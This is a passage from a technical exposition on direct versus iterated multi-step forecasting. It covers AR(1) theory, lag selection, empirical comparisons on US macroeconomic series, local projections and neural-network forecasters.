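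Regressing each value directly on the value two periods earlier gives the true coefficient, 0.5. The direct forecast's only remaining error is the noise e(t+2), so its MSFE is σ², or 75% of the variance of y. With the mean as the benchmark, the out-of-sample R² is 0.25 for the direct forecast and zero for the iterated forecast.

For any stationary series and a one-lag model, Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, gives the ratio of the two MSFEs at two periods, ignoring estimation error:

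iterated MSFE / direct MSFE = 1 + (r2 − r1²)² / (1 − r2²)

r1 is the correlation between values one period apart, and r2 is the correlation between values two periods apart. In the example r1 is 0 and r2 is 0.5, so the ratio is 1.33. The direct forecast has no advantage if r2 = r1², as in a true AR(1).

Most mistakes raise the MSFE by less than this one. For example, if each value depends only on the current shock and the previous one, the correlation disappears after one period, and the right two-period forecast is the mean. The iterated forecast still keeps r1² of the current deviation from the mean. Since r1 cannot exceed 0.5 for such a series, the iterated forecast's MSFE is at most 6.25 percent higher than the direct forecast's.

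The example also depends on using only one lag. With two lags, the one-period regression gives coefficients of 0 and 0.5, and the iterated two-period forecast is correct.

### When the iterated forecast wins

Now let the one-lag model be correct, with ρ = 0.5 and a mean of zero that the forecaster knows:

y(t+1) = ρ·y(t) + e(t+1)

The best two-period forecast is ρ²·y(t), so both methods aim at the coefficient 0.25. They differ in how precisely they estimate it.

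In a large sample, the one-period estimate of ρ has a variance of (1 − ρ²)/T, where T is the number of observations. The iterated method squares the estimate. A small error δ in ρ changes ρ² by about 2ρδ, so the variance of the squared estimate is (2ρ)² times as large:

variance, iterated = 4ρ²(1 − ρ²)/T = 0.75/T

For the direct method, substitute the equation into itself:

y(t+2) = ρ²·y(t) + w(t), where w(t) = e(t+2) + ρ·e(t+1)

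The direct estimate misses ρ² by the sum of y(t)·w(t) divided by the sum of y(t)². Write V for the variance of y, which is σ²/(1 − ρ²). The denominator is about T·V. Each term in the numerator has variance V·σ²(1 + ρ²), but neighboring terms are correlated, because w(t) and w(t+1) both contain the shock e(t+2). Their covariance is the covariance of y(t) and y(t+1), which is ρV, times ρσ². Each term has two neighbors, which raises the variance of the numerator from T·Vσ²(1 + ρ²) to T·Vσ²(1 + 3ρ²). Dividing by (T·V)² gives

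variance, direct = (1 − ρ²)(1 + 3ρ²)/T = 1.31/T

The direct estimate is noisier because its outcomes overlap and because it does not use the fact that the two-period coefficient must be the square of the one-period coefficient.

The same reasoning extends to longer horizons. The table gives the large-sample variance of each estimate, multiplied by T.

| Horizon | Iterated, ρ = 0.5 | Direct, ρ = 0.5 | Iterated, ρ = 0.9 | Direct, ρ = 0.9 |
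| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 5.94 |

With ρ = 0.5, the true ten-period coefficient is 0.001. The iterated estimate is almost exactly right, because any estimate of ρ near 0.5 is close to zero when raised to the tenth power. The direct method estimates the ten-period coefficient separately, with a standard error of 0.13 for 100 observations.

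Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, proved that in large samples iterated forecasts never have more estimation error than direct ones when the system is linear and stable and the forecaster observes every relevant variable. The gap grows with the horizon. For a single series with one lag, it shrinks as ρ approaches one, but in a system of several variables it can remain if at least one component dies out quickly.

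### How much is at stake

Choosing the worse method raises the MSFE far more in the skipped-period example than in the AR(1) example. In the AR(1) example, the noise in the two-period outcome has a variance of 1.25σ². Estimation error adds 1.00σ²/T to the MSFE of the iterated forecast and 1.75σ²/T to that of the direct forecast. With 100 observations the MSFEs are 1.260σ² and 1.268σ², so the worse method raises the MSFE by 0.6 percent. In the skipped-period example it raises the MSFE by 33 percent, and more data does not reduce this difference.

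But few series depart from the one-lag model so completely. Let d be the gap between the true two-period coefficient and the square of the one-period coefficient. Iterating adds d²·V to the MSFE, but near ρ = 0.5 it reduces estimation error by 0.56·V/T. The two methods therefore have the same MSFE when d is 0.75/√T, which is 0.075 for 100 observations and 0.038 for 400.

This break-even gap equals the standard error of the difference between the direct and iterated estimates, so a forecaster whose two estimates differ by 0.1 has little evidence about which method is better. The same problem arose with the extra predictor in the section on estimation error, where the break-even coefficient was also one standard error from zero.

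### How a small error compounds

An error in the one-period model carries through every later step. Suppose a predictor's true persistence is 0.90 and the forecaster estimates 0.95. The one-period forecasts are nearly identical. Over ten periods, by the formula in the previous section, the total response of the outcome is the one-period slope times 1 + ρ + … + ρ⁹. That sum is 6.5 for ρ = 0.90 and 8.0 for ρ = 0.95, so an error of under 6 percent in ρ produces a 23 percent error in the ten-period response.

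Errors of this size are normal. With fifty years of data, the standard error of the estimate of ρ is about 0.06. Least squares also underestimates ρ, as the previous section explained, here by about 0.074. The average estimate is therefore about 0.826, which gives a ten-year response of 4.9 instead of 6.5.

Compounding can enlarge or shrink an error in ρ, depending on how persistent the series is. An error δ in ρ changes the coefficient for a single period h steps ahead by about h·ρ^(h−1)·δ. At ten periods, this multiplies the error by 3.9 if ρ is 0.9, and by 0.02 if ρ is 0.5. When a series returns to its mean quickly, errors in its estimated persistence hardly affect distant forecasts, because those forecasts are close to the mean. Compounding enlarges errors most for valuation ratios, interest rates and other slow-moving variables, which are also the usual predictors at long horizons.

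### Why the best one-period fit can be the wrong model for ten periods

Least squares on one-period data gives the coefficients that minimize one-period errors. If the model is correct, those coefficients are also the best ones for every other horizon, but if it's wrong, the best coefficients depend on the horizon.

For the skipped-period process, no single coefficient in a one-lag model gives the right forecast at both horizons. An iterated model would need a one-period coefficient of 0.71 to give the right two-period forecast, because 0.71² is about 0.5. With that coefficient, the one-period forecasts would be poor, with an MSFE 1.5 times the variance of y.

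A more realistic case is a slow-moving series with noise on top. Suppose half the variance of y comes from a component with persistence 0.95 and the other half is fresh noise each period. The best one-lag coefficient for one period ahead is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Raised to the tenth power, this is 0.0006, so the iterated ten-period forecast is almost exactly the mean. The true ten-period coefficient is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.30, and a direct forecast with it would explain 9 percent of the variance. The iterated forecast does worse because the noise makes y look less persistent than its slow component is. More lags would help, because an average of many past values reveals the slow component, but they also add coefficients to estimate.

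Iterated forecasts can also overstate how much of a deviation will last. Somalwar and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable pushes the series up or down for long stretches. The hidden variable and the series both have a persistence of 0.9, and the forecaster sees only the series, with some measurement noise. The one-period coefficient is 0.99, so the iterated model predicts that 80 percent of the current deviation will remain after twenty periods, whereas the best twenty-period coefficient is 0.37. The iterated forecast's MSFE at that horizon is about 5 percent above the variance of the series, which is worse than forecasting the mean, while the direct forecast explains about 14 percent of the variance.

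An intermediate method keeps the one-period model but chooses its coefficients to minimize errors at the target horizon, or over all horizons up to it. Somalwar and colleagues proved that when the model is correct, this method has at least as much estimation error as the ordinary iterated forecast and at most as much as the direct one. They also proved that when the model leaves out a relevant variable, the method's bias is at least as large as the direct forecast's and at most as large as the iterated forecast's. In a simulation of a nonlinear process, with 300 observations and horizons of 5 to 25 periods, the three methods ranked in the same order in each case.

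A forecaster can also combine the methods. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes hybrids that first produce iterated forecasts and then use a direct regression to predict and correct their errors.

### Choosing the model for the target horizon

If the best coefficients depend on the horizon, the best number of lags may too. Chevillon describes a version of AIC that Findley proposed in 1983 for this purpose. For each candidate number of lags, the forecaster runs the direct h-period regression on the same observations and computes AIC from its residuals. The forecaster then chooses the number of lags with the lowest AIC. On two textbook series, Findley's method lowered the MSFE at five and ten periods by 2.6 to 10.6 percent.

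AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient is too small when outcomes overlap. For an AR(1) with ρ = 0.9 and a ten-period horizon, the penalty corresponds to an increase of 4.6σ²/T in the MSFE from estimating the coefficient. Based on the variance in the table above, the increase is 31σ²/T. AIC will therefore tend to keep too many lags at long horizons.

An iterated model can also be tuned to the horizon. Marcellino and colleagues follow the usual practice of choosing the model's lags by the one-period fit, but they mention that Bhansali and Schorfheide suggest using the errors of the iterated h-period forecasts instead.

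Even the true number of lags can be the wrong choice. Ing (2004), in *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order*, shows this with a class of processes that includes the skipped-period one. That process has two lags, and the iterated forecast with two lags is unbiased. But the best two-period forecast uses only y(t), so a direct regression needs just one coefficient. Ing's formulas give the estimation error of each forecast:

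| Two-period forecast | Estimation error added to the MSFE |
| --- | --- |
| Iterated, two lags | 1.25σ²/T |
| Direct, one lag | 1.00σ²/T |
| Direct, two lags | 2.00σ²/T |

The iterated forecaster has to estimate the first coefficient, whose true value is zero, and the error in this estimate enters the forecast. The direct forecaster with one lag avoids this error.

At a three-period horizon, the ranking of direct and iterated forecasts depends on the size of the coefficients. Ing simulated four two-lag processes in which the best three-period forecast again needs only the current value. The direct one-lag forecast had about two thirds of the estimation error of the iterated two-lag forecast in the process with the strongest dependence on the past, and about 1.76 times as much in the process with the weakest. Since a forecaster doesn't know the coefficients, knowing the number of lags isn't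 enough to pick the better method.

Ing's solution is a form of pseudo-out-of-sample test that runs through the whole sample.

1. Make one-period forecasts at every origin with each number of lags, and add up the squared errors. The number of lags with the lowest total becomes the minimum for the iterated forecasts.
2. Make h-period forecasts at every origin, iterated and direct, with each permitted number of lags, and add up the squared errors.
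3. Use the combination of method and lags with the lowest total.

Ing proved that, as the sample grows, this procedure settles on the best combination with probability one. Convergence can be slow, because the expected difference between two unbiased methods' totals grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. For the skipped-period process with 1,000 observations, the iterated two-lag forecast's total should exceed the direct one-lag forecast's by less than 2σ², out of about 1,000σ². Chance can easily hide such a difference. The procedure is much more reliable when one of the methods is biased, because the difference then grows in proportion to the sample size. *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009) extends the approach to series that don't return to a fixed mean.

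### From Cox to Schorfheide

Chevillon's survey traces the idea back to a 1961 paper by David Cox on exponential smoothing, which forecasts a series by a weighted average of its past values, with the largest weights on recent ones. Cox showed that if the mean of the series can shift, the best weights depend on the forecast horizon. Tiao and Xu extended this result in 1993. On a standard test series, their best weights became more even as the horizon grew, and from 15 periods on the best forecast was the plain average of past values. Beyond about seven periods, the iterated forecast had roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times the squared error of the forecast with weights chosen for the horizon, although both errors were computed from only 57 overlapping forecasts.

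Johnston in 1974 and Kabaila in 1981 proved that fitting a correct model to multi-period errors does not improve its coefficients in large samples, because one-period errors give the most precise estimates. After this, the main argument for direct forecasts had to be that they could do better when the model was wrong.

Findley analyzed a one-lag model fitted to a process that does not follow that model. The best direct coefficient is the correlation between values h periods apart, and the best one-period coefficient to iterate is the h-th root of that correlation. If h is even and the correlation is negative, it has no real h-th root, so iterating a one-lag model cannot match the best direct forecast.

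In 1991, Weiss proved that choosing coefficients to minimize multi-period errors gives the lowest possible multi-period MSFE for the given model in large samples, even if the model leaves out variables or has the wrong form. In simulations with 100 observations, though, this method beat the ordinary one only when the series was close to a random walk or the model left out a relevant lag of an outside variable. For processes that no finite number of lags can describe exactly, which Bhansali studied, Marcellino and colleagues report that direct forecasts with lags chosen by AIC reach a lower error in large samples than any iterated forecast can.

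Ing showed in 2003 that iterating is more accurate in large samples if the model has at least as many lags as the true process, but the direct forecast is more accurate if the model has fewer.

Most forecasters face model bias and estimation error of similar size, a case these large-sample results leave out. With unlimited data, any fixed error in the model outweighs estimation error, so the direct forecast is more accurate even if the one-period model is only slightly wrong. *VAR forecasting under misspecification* (Schorfheide, 2005) keeps the two comparable by studying models whose error shrinks as the sample grows. Gonzalez Casasus (2026) uses the same setup, with an extra term of size α/√T that the forecaster's model omits. The break-even gap of 0.75/√T above is an example of this balance. Schorfheide (2005) concludes that severe misspecification favors fitting to multi-period errors,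 and offers a criterion that chooses the number of lags and the method together. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) adds the choice of how much shrinkage to use, which is how strongly to pull the coefficients toward simple starting values to limit estimation error.

Researchers disagree about how common the cases that favor direct forecasts are. According to Marcellino and colleagues, theorists tended to prefer direct forecasts because a model with few lags is unlikely to be correct. Chevillon and Hendry (2005), in *Non-parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, argue that in finite samples the direct method gains only if the model is wrong and the process is also non-stationary, for example because its mean has shifted. That is too strong as a general rule, since the direct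 forecast wins clearly in the skipped-period process, which is stationary, but it is a better guide at long horizons. In a stationary series, both forecasts converge to the mean as the horizon grows, so a bias in the iterated forecast usually disappears. In the skipped-period process, the direct forecast's advantage falls from 25 percent of the variance at two periods to 6 percent at four and 0.1 percent at ten.

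### Noise, bias and variance in nonlinear models

The usual summary of this theory is that iterated forecasts have high bias and low variance, and direct forecasts the reverse. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether this also holds for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

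expected error = noise + structural bias + estimation variance

Noise is the error of the best possible forecast. Structural bias is the extra error that even the best model of the chosen type makes, and more data doesn't reduce it. Estimation variance is the further error from fitting the model to a limited sample.

For linear models, Green and colleagues find no difference in structural bias. Take a one-period model with two lags and coefficients b1 and b2. Iterating it once gives a two-period forecast of

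(b1² + b2)·y(t) + b1·b2·y(t−1)

For any pair of two-period coefficients, there are values of b1 and b2 that produce it. Finding those values means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real solution. The iterated model can therefore make every forecast that the direct model can.

This result is consistent with the examples above. It describes what an iterated model could do with the right coefficients, but a forecaster who fits the model to one-period errors may get the wrong ones. The result also depends on the number of lags. With a single lag, the iterated two-period coefficient is b1², which can't be negative, so Findley's problem returns. Finally, Green and colleagues consider one horizon at a time, while Somalwar and colleagues require the same coefficients to serve every horizon up to the target, which gives the iterated model less freedom and can leave it with more bias.

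In nonlinear models, iteration can create terms that the direct model lacks. Suppose the one-period model also includes the product of the two lags, with coefficient b3. Substituting the model into itself gives a two-period forecast with five terms:

(b1² + b2)·y(t) + b1b2·y(t−1) + b3(b1 + b2)·y(t)y(t−1) + b1b3·y(t)² + b3²·y(t)²y(t−1)

A direct model of the same form has three terms and no squares. If the one-period model is correct, the iterated forecast is exactly right and the direct one is biased because it omits the last two terms. If the true two-period relationship needs only the first three terms, but with coefficients that the iterated model can't produce, the direct model has less bias.

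Iterating a nonlinear model can also bias the forecast. If each value depends on the square of the one before it, forecasting two steps ahead requires the average square of the next value. Iterating instead uses the square of its average, which is smaller by the variance of the forecast error.

Green and colleagues generalize the step from δ to 2ρδ in the AR(1) example to approximate the estimation variance of an iterated forecast. It is approximately the variance of the one-period forecast times a factor that measures how strongly the multi-period coefficients respond to small changes in the one-period ones. In simulations of a two-lag process, the approximation was almost exact when the series had no measurement noise. It broke down as the noise increased, because the noise biased the one-period estimates, as in the slow-moving series above. Larger shocks to the process itself tended to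 favor iteration, and larger measurement noise favored the direct forecast.

Green and colleagues also trained small neural networks on ETTm1, a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings. Each network used 50 lags to forecast two steps ahead and had only two hidden units, so that its error would come from its limited form rather than a shortage of data. Over 50 training runs, the iterated network had lower average error than the direct one on both the training and the test data, but its test error varied more between runs. The experiment covers only one dataset and a two-step horizon, far shorter than the horizons where compounding matters most. The iterated network was also a version of the in-between method, because it was trained on its two-step errors. The result shows that iteration can make a small nonlinear model more flexible, but a network trained only on one-step errors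 might not share the advantage.

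## Direct and iterated forecasts compared on data

Whether direct or iterated forecasts are more accurate depends on how wrong the one-period model is, which a forecaster rarely knows. Marcellino and colleagues therefore compared the two methods on a large collection of US series. The largest earlier study they knew of covered nine series and had mixed results. Ang, Piazzesi and Wei had found that iterated forecasts of US GDP growth from a short-term interest rate and the term spread were more accurate than direct ones, at least during the 1990s.

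### 170 monthly series

Marcellino and colleagues used 170 data series running from 1959 to 2002 and forecast each one 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead from its own past. The data include 38 series on income, output and sales, 27 on employment, 37 on construction, inventories and orders, 33 on interest rates and asset prices, and 35 on prices, wages and money. For series that trend, they modeled monthly changes and then converted the forecasts back to levels.

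They chose the number of lags in four ways: always four, always twelve, or up to twelve chosen by AIC or by BIC. For direct forecasts, they computed AIC and BIC from the residuals of the regression for the target horizon. For most series, the replay starts in January 1979 and uses an expanding window, and they chose the lags again each month.

The table gives the direct forecast's MSFE divided by the iterated forecast's. The last two columns give the 10th and 90th percentiles of this ratio across series at 24 months.

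| Lags | Mean, 3 months | Mean, 6 months | Mean, 12 months | Mean, 24 months | Lowest tenth, 24 months | Highest tenth, 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1.29 |

Direct and iterated forecasts performed almost equally well up to a year ahead. At two years, the direct forecast was 5 to 10 percent worse on average, and for a tenth of the series it was more than 20 percent worse under every lag rule. Among the eight combinations of method and lag rule, the one with the lowest MSFE was iterated for 70 percent of the series at three months and 81 percent at 24 months.

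A 2004 draft by Marcellino and colleagues gives the number of series as 171, probably because its data appendix lists one stock index twice. Its text reports the same results.

Extra estimation error would explain why direct forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens. If so, they should catch up with iterated forecasts as the estimation sample grows, and they did improve slightly relative to them in the second half of the test period.

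### Testing whether the one-period models are wrong

A ratio below one for some series could be due to chance, so Marcellino and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the ratios to expect if the iterated forecasts came from correct models.

1. Fit a one-period autoregression to each series and keep the residuals.
2. Describe the residuals with four common factors plus noise specific to each series, separately for the years before and after the start of 1983, when many US series became less volatile.
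3. Generate 200 artificial data sets of 170 series from these models.
4. Run the whole replay, with both methods, on each data set.

In the artificial data the one-period model is correct by construction, so the direct forecast only adds estimation error and its ratio tends to exceed one. A ratio of one on real data can therefore be evidence against the one-period model. With four lags, the mean ratio on real data at 12 months is 1.00, and none of the 200 artificial data sets gave a lower one. With twelve lags it is 1.03, and all 200 gave a lower one. Four lags are measurably too few for some series, but with twelve there is no sign of an error that direct forecasts can correct.

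### Why long lags remove the direct method's advantage

Nearly all of the direct method's success came from the 35 series on prices, wages and money. For the other 135 series, the mean ratio of direct to iterated MSFE with four lags rises from 1.00 at three months to 1.09 at 24. The next table covers only the 35 series and shows each MSFE as a ratio to that of the iterated forecast with four lags.

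| Method | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iterated, 12 lags | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Direct, 12 lags | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

At 12 months, switching from the iterated to the direct method cuts the MSFE by 13 percent, while adding eight lags to the iterated method cuts it by 20 percent. When both methods use twelve lags, the mean ratio of direct to iterated MSFE is 1.00.

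Monthly inflation consists of a slow trend and a lot of short-lived noise. Marcellino and colleagues estimated models for the eight price and wage series on which direct forecasts gained the most. For clothing prices, the estimated model implies that the best forecast of inflation is very nearly a weighted average of all past inflation, with each month's weight 0.93 times that of the month after it. The latest four months therefore get only 25 percent of the total weight, and the latest twelve get 58 percent.

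The table illustrates this with the slow-moving series from the previous section, which is half persistent component and half fresh noise. It gives the share of variance that the direct and iterated forecasts each explain ten periods ahead, leaving out estimation error.

| Lags | Iterated | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| 12 | 13.7% | 13.7% |

Four observations are too few to average out the noise, so the iterated forecast still understates the slow component. With twelve lags the one-period model is almost correct, so the direct method has little error to fix.

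Since prices need many lags and most other series need few, a rule that picks the number of lags for each series should do well for both. Iterated forecasts with lags chosen by one such rule, AIC, had the lowest or joint lowest average MSFE at every horizon. The results were similar when Marcellino and colleagues forecast 2,000 random pairs of series with two-variable models. At 24 months the mean ratio was between 1.06 and 1.16, depending on the lag rule.

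### Adding factors from many series

With many outside predictors, an iterated forecast needs a very large VAR. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2009), in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, used a smaller one by condensing each of the five groups of series into one factor, a weighted average that captures as much of the group's common movement as possible. They used AIC or BIC to choose which factors and lags enter the equation for the outcome, and a separate VAR to forecast the factors from their own past. They kept the same 170 series and test period but used rolling windows of 120 or 240 months, which fix the sample size and make its effect easier to see.

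The table gives their results for models without factors. Each figure is an average MSFE relative to that of the iterated forecast with AIC and a 120-month window.

| Window (months) | Lag rule | Iterated, 12 months | Direct, 12 months | Iterated, 24 months | Direct, 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | AIC | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 120 | BIC | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
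| 240 | AIC | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 240 | BIC | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.10 |

Direct forecasts do worst with the short window and the long horizon. They outperform iterated forecasts only with the long window and BIC, which selects about two lags on average, again too few for the iterated model.

With AIC, adding factors to the iterated model improved forecasts for a majority of the series at every horizon and with both windows. But the factors raised the average MSFE at horizons of six months or more, because they worsened the forecasts of prices, wages and money. Among models with factors, the iterated method did better on average with 120 months of data, and the direct method did better at most horizons with 240.

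A simulation by Pesaran and colleagues suggests why direct forecasts can gain when there are many candidate predictors. It has a chain of four variables in which the fourth helps predict the third, the third helps predict the second, and the second helps predict the outcome. The fourth variable affects the outcome only after three periods, so choosing predictors for the best one-period forecast tends to drop it, while choosing them at the target horizon can keep it. With strong predictability and 240 observations, the direct forecast's MSFE was 8 percent lower than the iterated forecast's at six periods, but 3 percent higher at 24. With 60 observations, it was 29 percent higher at 24 periods.

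Pesaran and colleagues also modified AIC and BIC to allow for overlapping outcomes, which improved direct forecasts in many cases. The journal version, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2011), *Variable selection, estimation and inference for multi-period forecasting problems*, adds an estimation method that allows for the correlation between the direct regression's errors and can also improve direct forecasts.

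### Conditional forecasts and the years after 2002

Central banks and bank supervisors often need a conditional forecast, which predicts one variable given an assumed future path for another, such as inflation over the next two years given a path for the interest rate. The iterated method starts from an ordinary VAR forecast and adjusts it for the difference between the assumed path and the path the VAR predicts. The direct method regresses the outcome on current data and the other variable's values over the whole horizon.

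McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, compared direct and iterated forecasts on 2,000 random pairs drawn from 121 US monthly series, using the path that the second variable actually took. They first repeated the two-variable experiment of Marcellino and colleagues on newer data and got nearly the same ratios, then varied the period. The table gives mean ratios of direct to iterated MSFE for conditional forecasts with four lags.

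| Estimation data start | Forecast period | All series, 12 months | All series, 24 months | Prices, wages and money, 12 months | Prices, wages and money, 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | 1979–2002 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1959 | 2003–2016 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1984 | 2003–2016 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

In the original period, the iterated method is again more accurate overall. In the later years its advantage almost disappears, and the direct method is much more accurate for prices, wages and money. McCracken and McGillicuddy found the same shift in ordinary forecasts. The shift also appeared in 150 three-variable models, each with one real, one nominal and one financial series.

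McCracken and McGillicuddy could only partly explain the shift. Direct forecasts should benefit from a longer estimation sample, but they did best with data starting in 1984, which gives a shorter one. The one-period models do not seem to have become worse either, because tests for misspecification rejected them less often on the newer data. McCracken and McGillicuddy also compared in-sample fit before and after 1984. For real variables such as output, the direct models' fit improved relative to the VARs' in 86 percent of cases. They suggest that simple models perform better when little is predictable, as was true of many US series after 1984. This explanation does not cover every group, though, because the direct models' relative fit mostly worsened for prices at three months and improved in only about half of cases for financial series.

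The later period is also short, with only seven separate two-year outcomes and one severe recession. At 12 months, the direct forecasts of prices, wages and money were significantly better in 27 percent of cases in the original period but only 12 percent in the last row of the table, even though the average gain more than doubled.

### Estimating a response is a different task

Economists also use h-period regressions to estimate how a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, affects other variables over time. Jordà introduced this method, called local projection, in 2005. McCracken and McGillicuddy point out that it is a special case of direct conditional forecasting. The iterated alternative is to estimate a VAR and trace the shock through it.

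The quantity of interest is the impulse response, which Gao, Liu and Peng (2026), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection*, define as the difference between the expected value of a series h periods ahead with a shock of size one today and its expected value with no shock, given the same earlier history. In their setup, this response equals the coefficient on the current value in the h-period regression.

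Researchers can check a forecast against the outcome, but they can't check an estimated response to a shock this way, because they never observe the same history both with and without the shock. They therefore compare methods on simulated data, where they know the true response. In *Local Projections vs. VARs* (2024), Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf simulated thousands of artificial economies that mimic US macroeconomic data and found that local projections had less bias than VARs but much higher variance at intermediate and long horizons. They recommend VAR methods unless the researcher cares overwhelmingly about bias.

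Estimating the response to a shock involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as forecasting, but an error in the coefficient matters more. In the previous section's AR(1) with ρ = 0.5, the direct estimate of a ten-period coefficient close to zero had a standard error of 0.13. That error raises the MSFE by less than 2 percent, but it gives a researcher who wants to know whether the shock has faded an interval from about −0.25 to 0.25, which is nearly useless. A forecaster can also accept a biased coefficient if it lowers the MSFE, whereas a confidence interval around a biased estimate may exclude the true response.

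### Neural-network forecasters

Machine-learning researchers call the iterated method "recursive" or "autoregressive". *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes it from three other strategies. The direct strategy uses a separate model for each horizon, the multi-step strategy uses one model that outputs all horizons at once, and the continuous strategy uses one model that takes the horizon as an input. Many papers on neural networks call the multi-step strategy "direct". A multi-step network shares most of its coefficients across horizons, whereas Marcellino and colleagues use a separate regression for each horizon.

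*Stratify* (2024) cites three earlier comparisons, which favor direct, multi-output and recursive (iterated) forecasts respectively. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) compared direct and iterated forecasts from transformers, the type of network behind language models, on long-horizon tasks. The direct versions did significantly better in both designs tested. The paper attributes this to errors accumulating as the network takes its own forecasts as inputs, and to training in which the network always saw true past values and so never learned to work with imperfect ones.

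Training can remove the second problem. *AROpt* (2026) trains networks for the iterated task with a new loss function. The new loss lowered the MSE by more than 10 percent at both short and long horizons, and a short-horizon network used repeatedly often beat larger networks trained directly for the long horizon. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) reduces the first problem by forecasting a block of periods at a time and feeding the whole block back. A 480-period forecast in blocks of 96 takes five iterations instead of 480.

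Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how multi-horizon training affects error at each horizon. They used seasonal autoregressions, which are closer than neural networks to the models of Marcellino and colleagues. They fitted these models to hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, first by the usual one-step likelihood and then by a score that rewards accuracy at many horizons and small revisions between successive forecasts. Fitting by the score raised the one-step MSE by 3.9 percent but lowered the MSE from three steps on, by as much as about 6 percent at 9 to 12 steps. The same models were fitted both ways, so the gain came from choosing the coefficients for the longer horizons, as in the intermediate method that Somalwar and colleagues analyzed.

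Warnings that errors accumulate in iterated forecasts can be too strong. *LeapTS* (2026) bounds the error of an iterated forecast by the one-step error times (λ^P − 1)/(λ − 1), where P is the number of steps and λ is the factor by which each step can enlarge an existing error. With λ = 1.05 and twelve steps, the bound is about 16 times the one-step error. The formula assumes λ above one, but in a stationary AR(1) each step shrinks an earlier error, multiplying it by the coefficient ρ, which is below one.

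*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) applies a similar argument to the frequency of the data, warning that a small bias in a daily model grows exponentially over 365 steps, much more than in a monthly model over 12. That is right for a given error in ρ, but ρ can also be estimated more precisely with daily data. Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with a monthly persistence of 0.9, and a forecaster has ten years of data. By the large-sample formula, the standard error of ρ is 0.040 with monthly data and 0.0014 with daily data. Carried forward one year, these become standard errors of 0.15 and 0.14 in the year-ahead coefficient. Iterating in daily steps therefore adds no extra error if the daily model is correct. The danger is that daily noise will make the estimated persistence too low, as also happened with four lags of monthly inflation.

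Results from neural network forecasting do not contradict the macroeconomic results. "Long-term" in the neural network literature usually means up to several hundred steps of data recorded hourly or more often, so a long series contains many separate outcomes. This makes estimation error less important relative to errors in the one-step model.

### From two years to five or ten

The macroeconomic comparisons stop at 24 months, but they can still help with longer horizons. Pesaran and colleagues show that, for a correct one-lag model, the difference between direct and iterated forecasts depends mainly on the ratio of the horizon to the sample length. A ten-year forecast from fifty years of data has a ratio of 0.2, the same as a 24-month forecast from 120 months, where direct forecasts were 22 percent worse than iterated ones with AIC. A five-year forecast from fifty years has the same ratio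 as a 24-month forecast from 240 months, where direct forecasts were 11 percent worse. In simulations with a similar setup, strong predictability and AIC, the direct forecast's MSFE at 24 periods was 2 percent higher than the iterated forecast's with 240 observations, 6 percent higher with 120 and 40 percent higher with 60.

The AR(1) formulas from the previous section also favor iterated forecasts. For a yearly series with ρ = 0.9 and a known mean, observed for fifty years, the noise that no forecast can remove at a ten-year horizon is 88 percent of the series' variance. Estimation error adds about 6 percent of the variance to the MSFE of the iterated forecast and 15 percent to that of the direct forecast, which is estimated from only 40 pairs of observations. The iterated forecast's MSFE is then 94 percent of the variance, while the direct forecast's is 103 percent, slightly worse than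 forecasting the mean.

These calculations assume that the one-period model is right, which is harder to defend at ten years. A slow component that hardly affects the next 24 months can dominate the next ten years, and a one-period regression with a few lags will understate it. This effect may already be visible within 24 months for prices, wages and money. In McCracken and McGillicuddy's last sample, the direct method's advantage on these series with four lags grew from 2 percent at 3 months to 18 percent at 12 and 22 percent at 24. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate at two years, but that does not mean they will be at five years for a variable like inflation.

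A test like that of Marcellino and colleagues could not settle whether direct or iterated forecasts are more accurate at ten years. Their 24-year test period contains twelve non-overlapping two-year outcomes but only two ten-year ones. Their 170 series provide less evidence than 170 independent series would, because they share the same recessions and inflation of the 1970s and 1980s.

A forecaster can still estimate both coefficients and compare their difference with the break-even gap from the previous section. If the difference is much larger than the gap, the one-period model is probably misspecified, and the evidence on prices suggests adding lags before switching methods.

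## How the horizon changes which predictor wins

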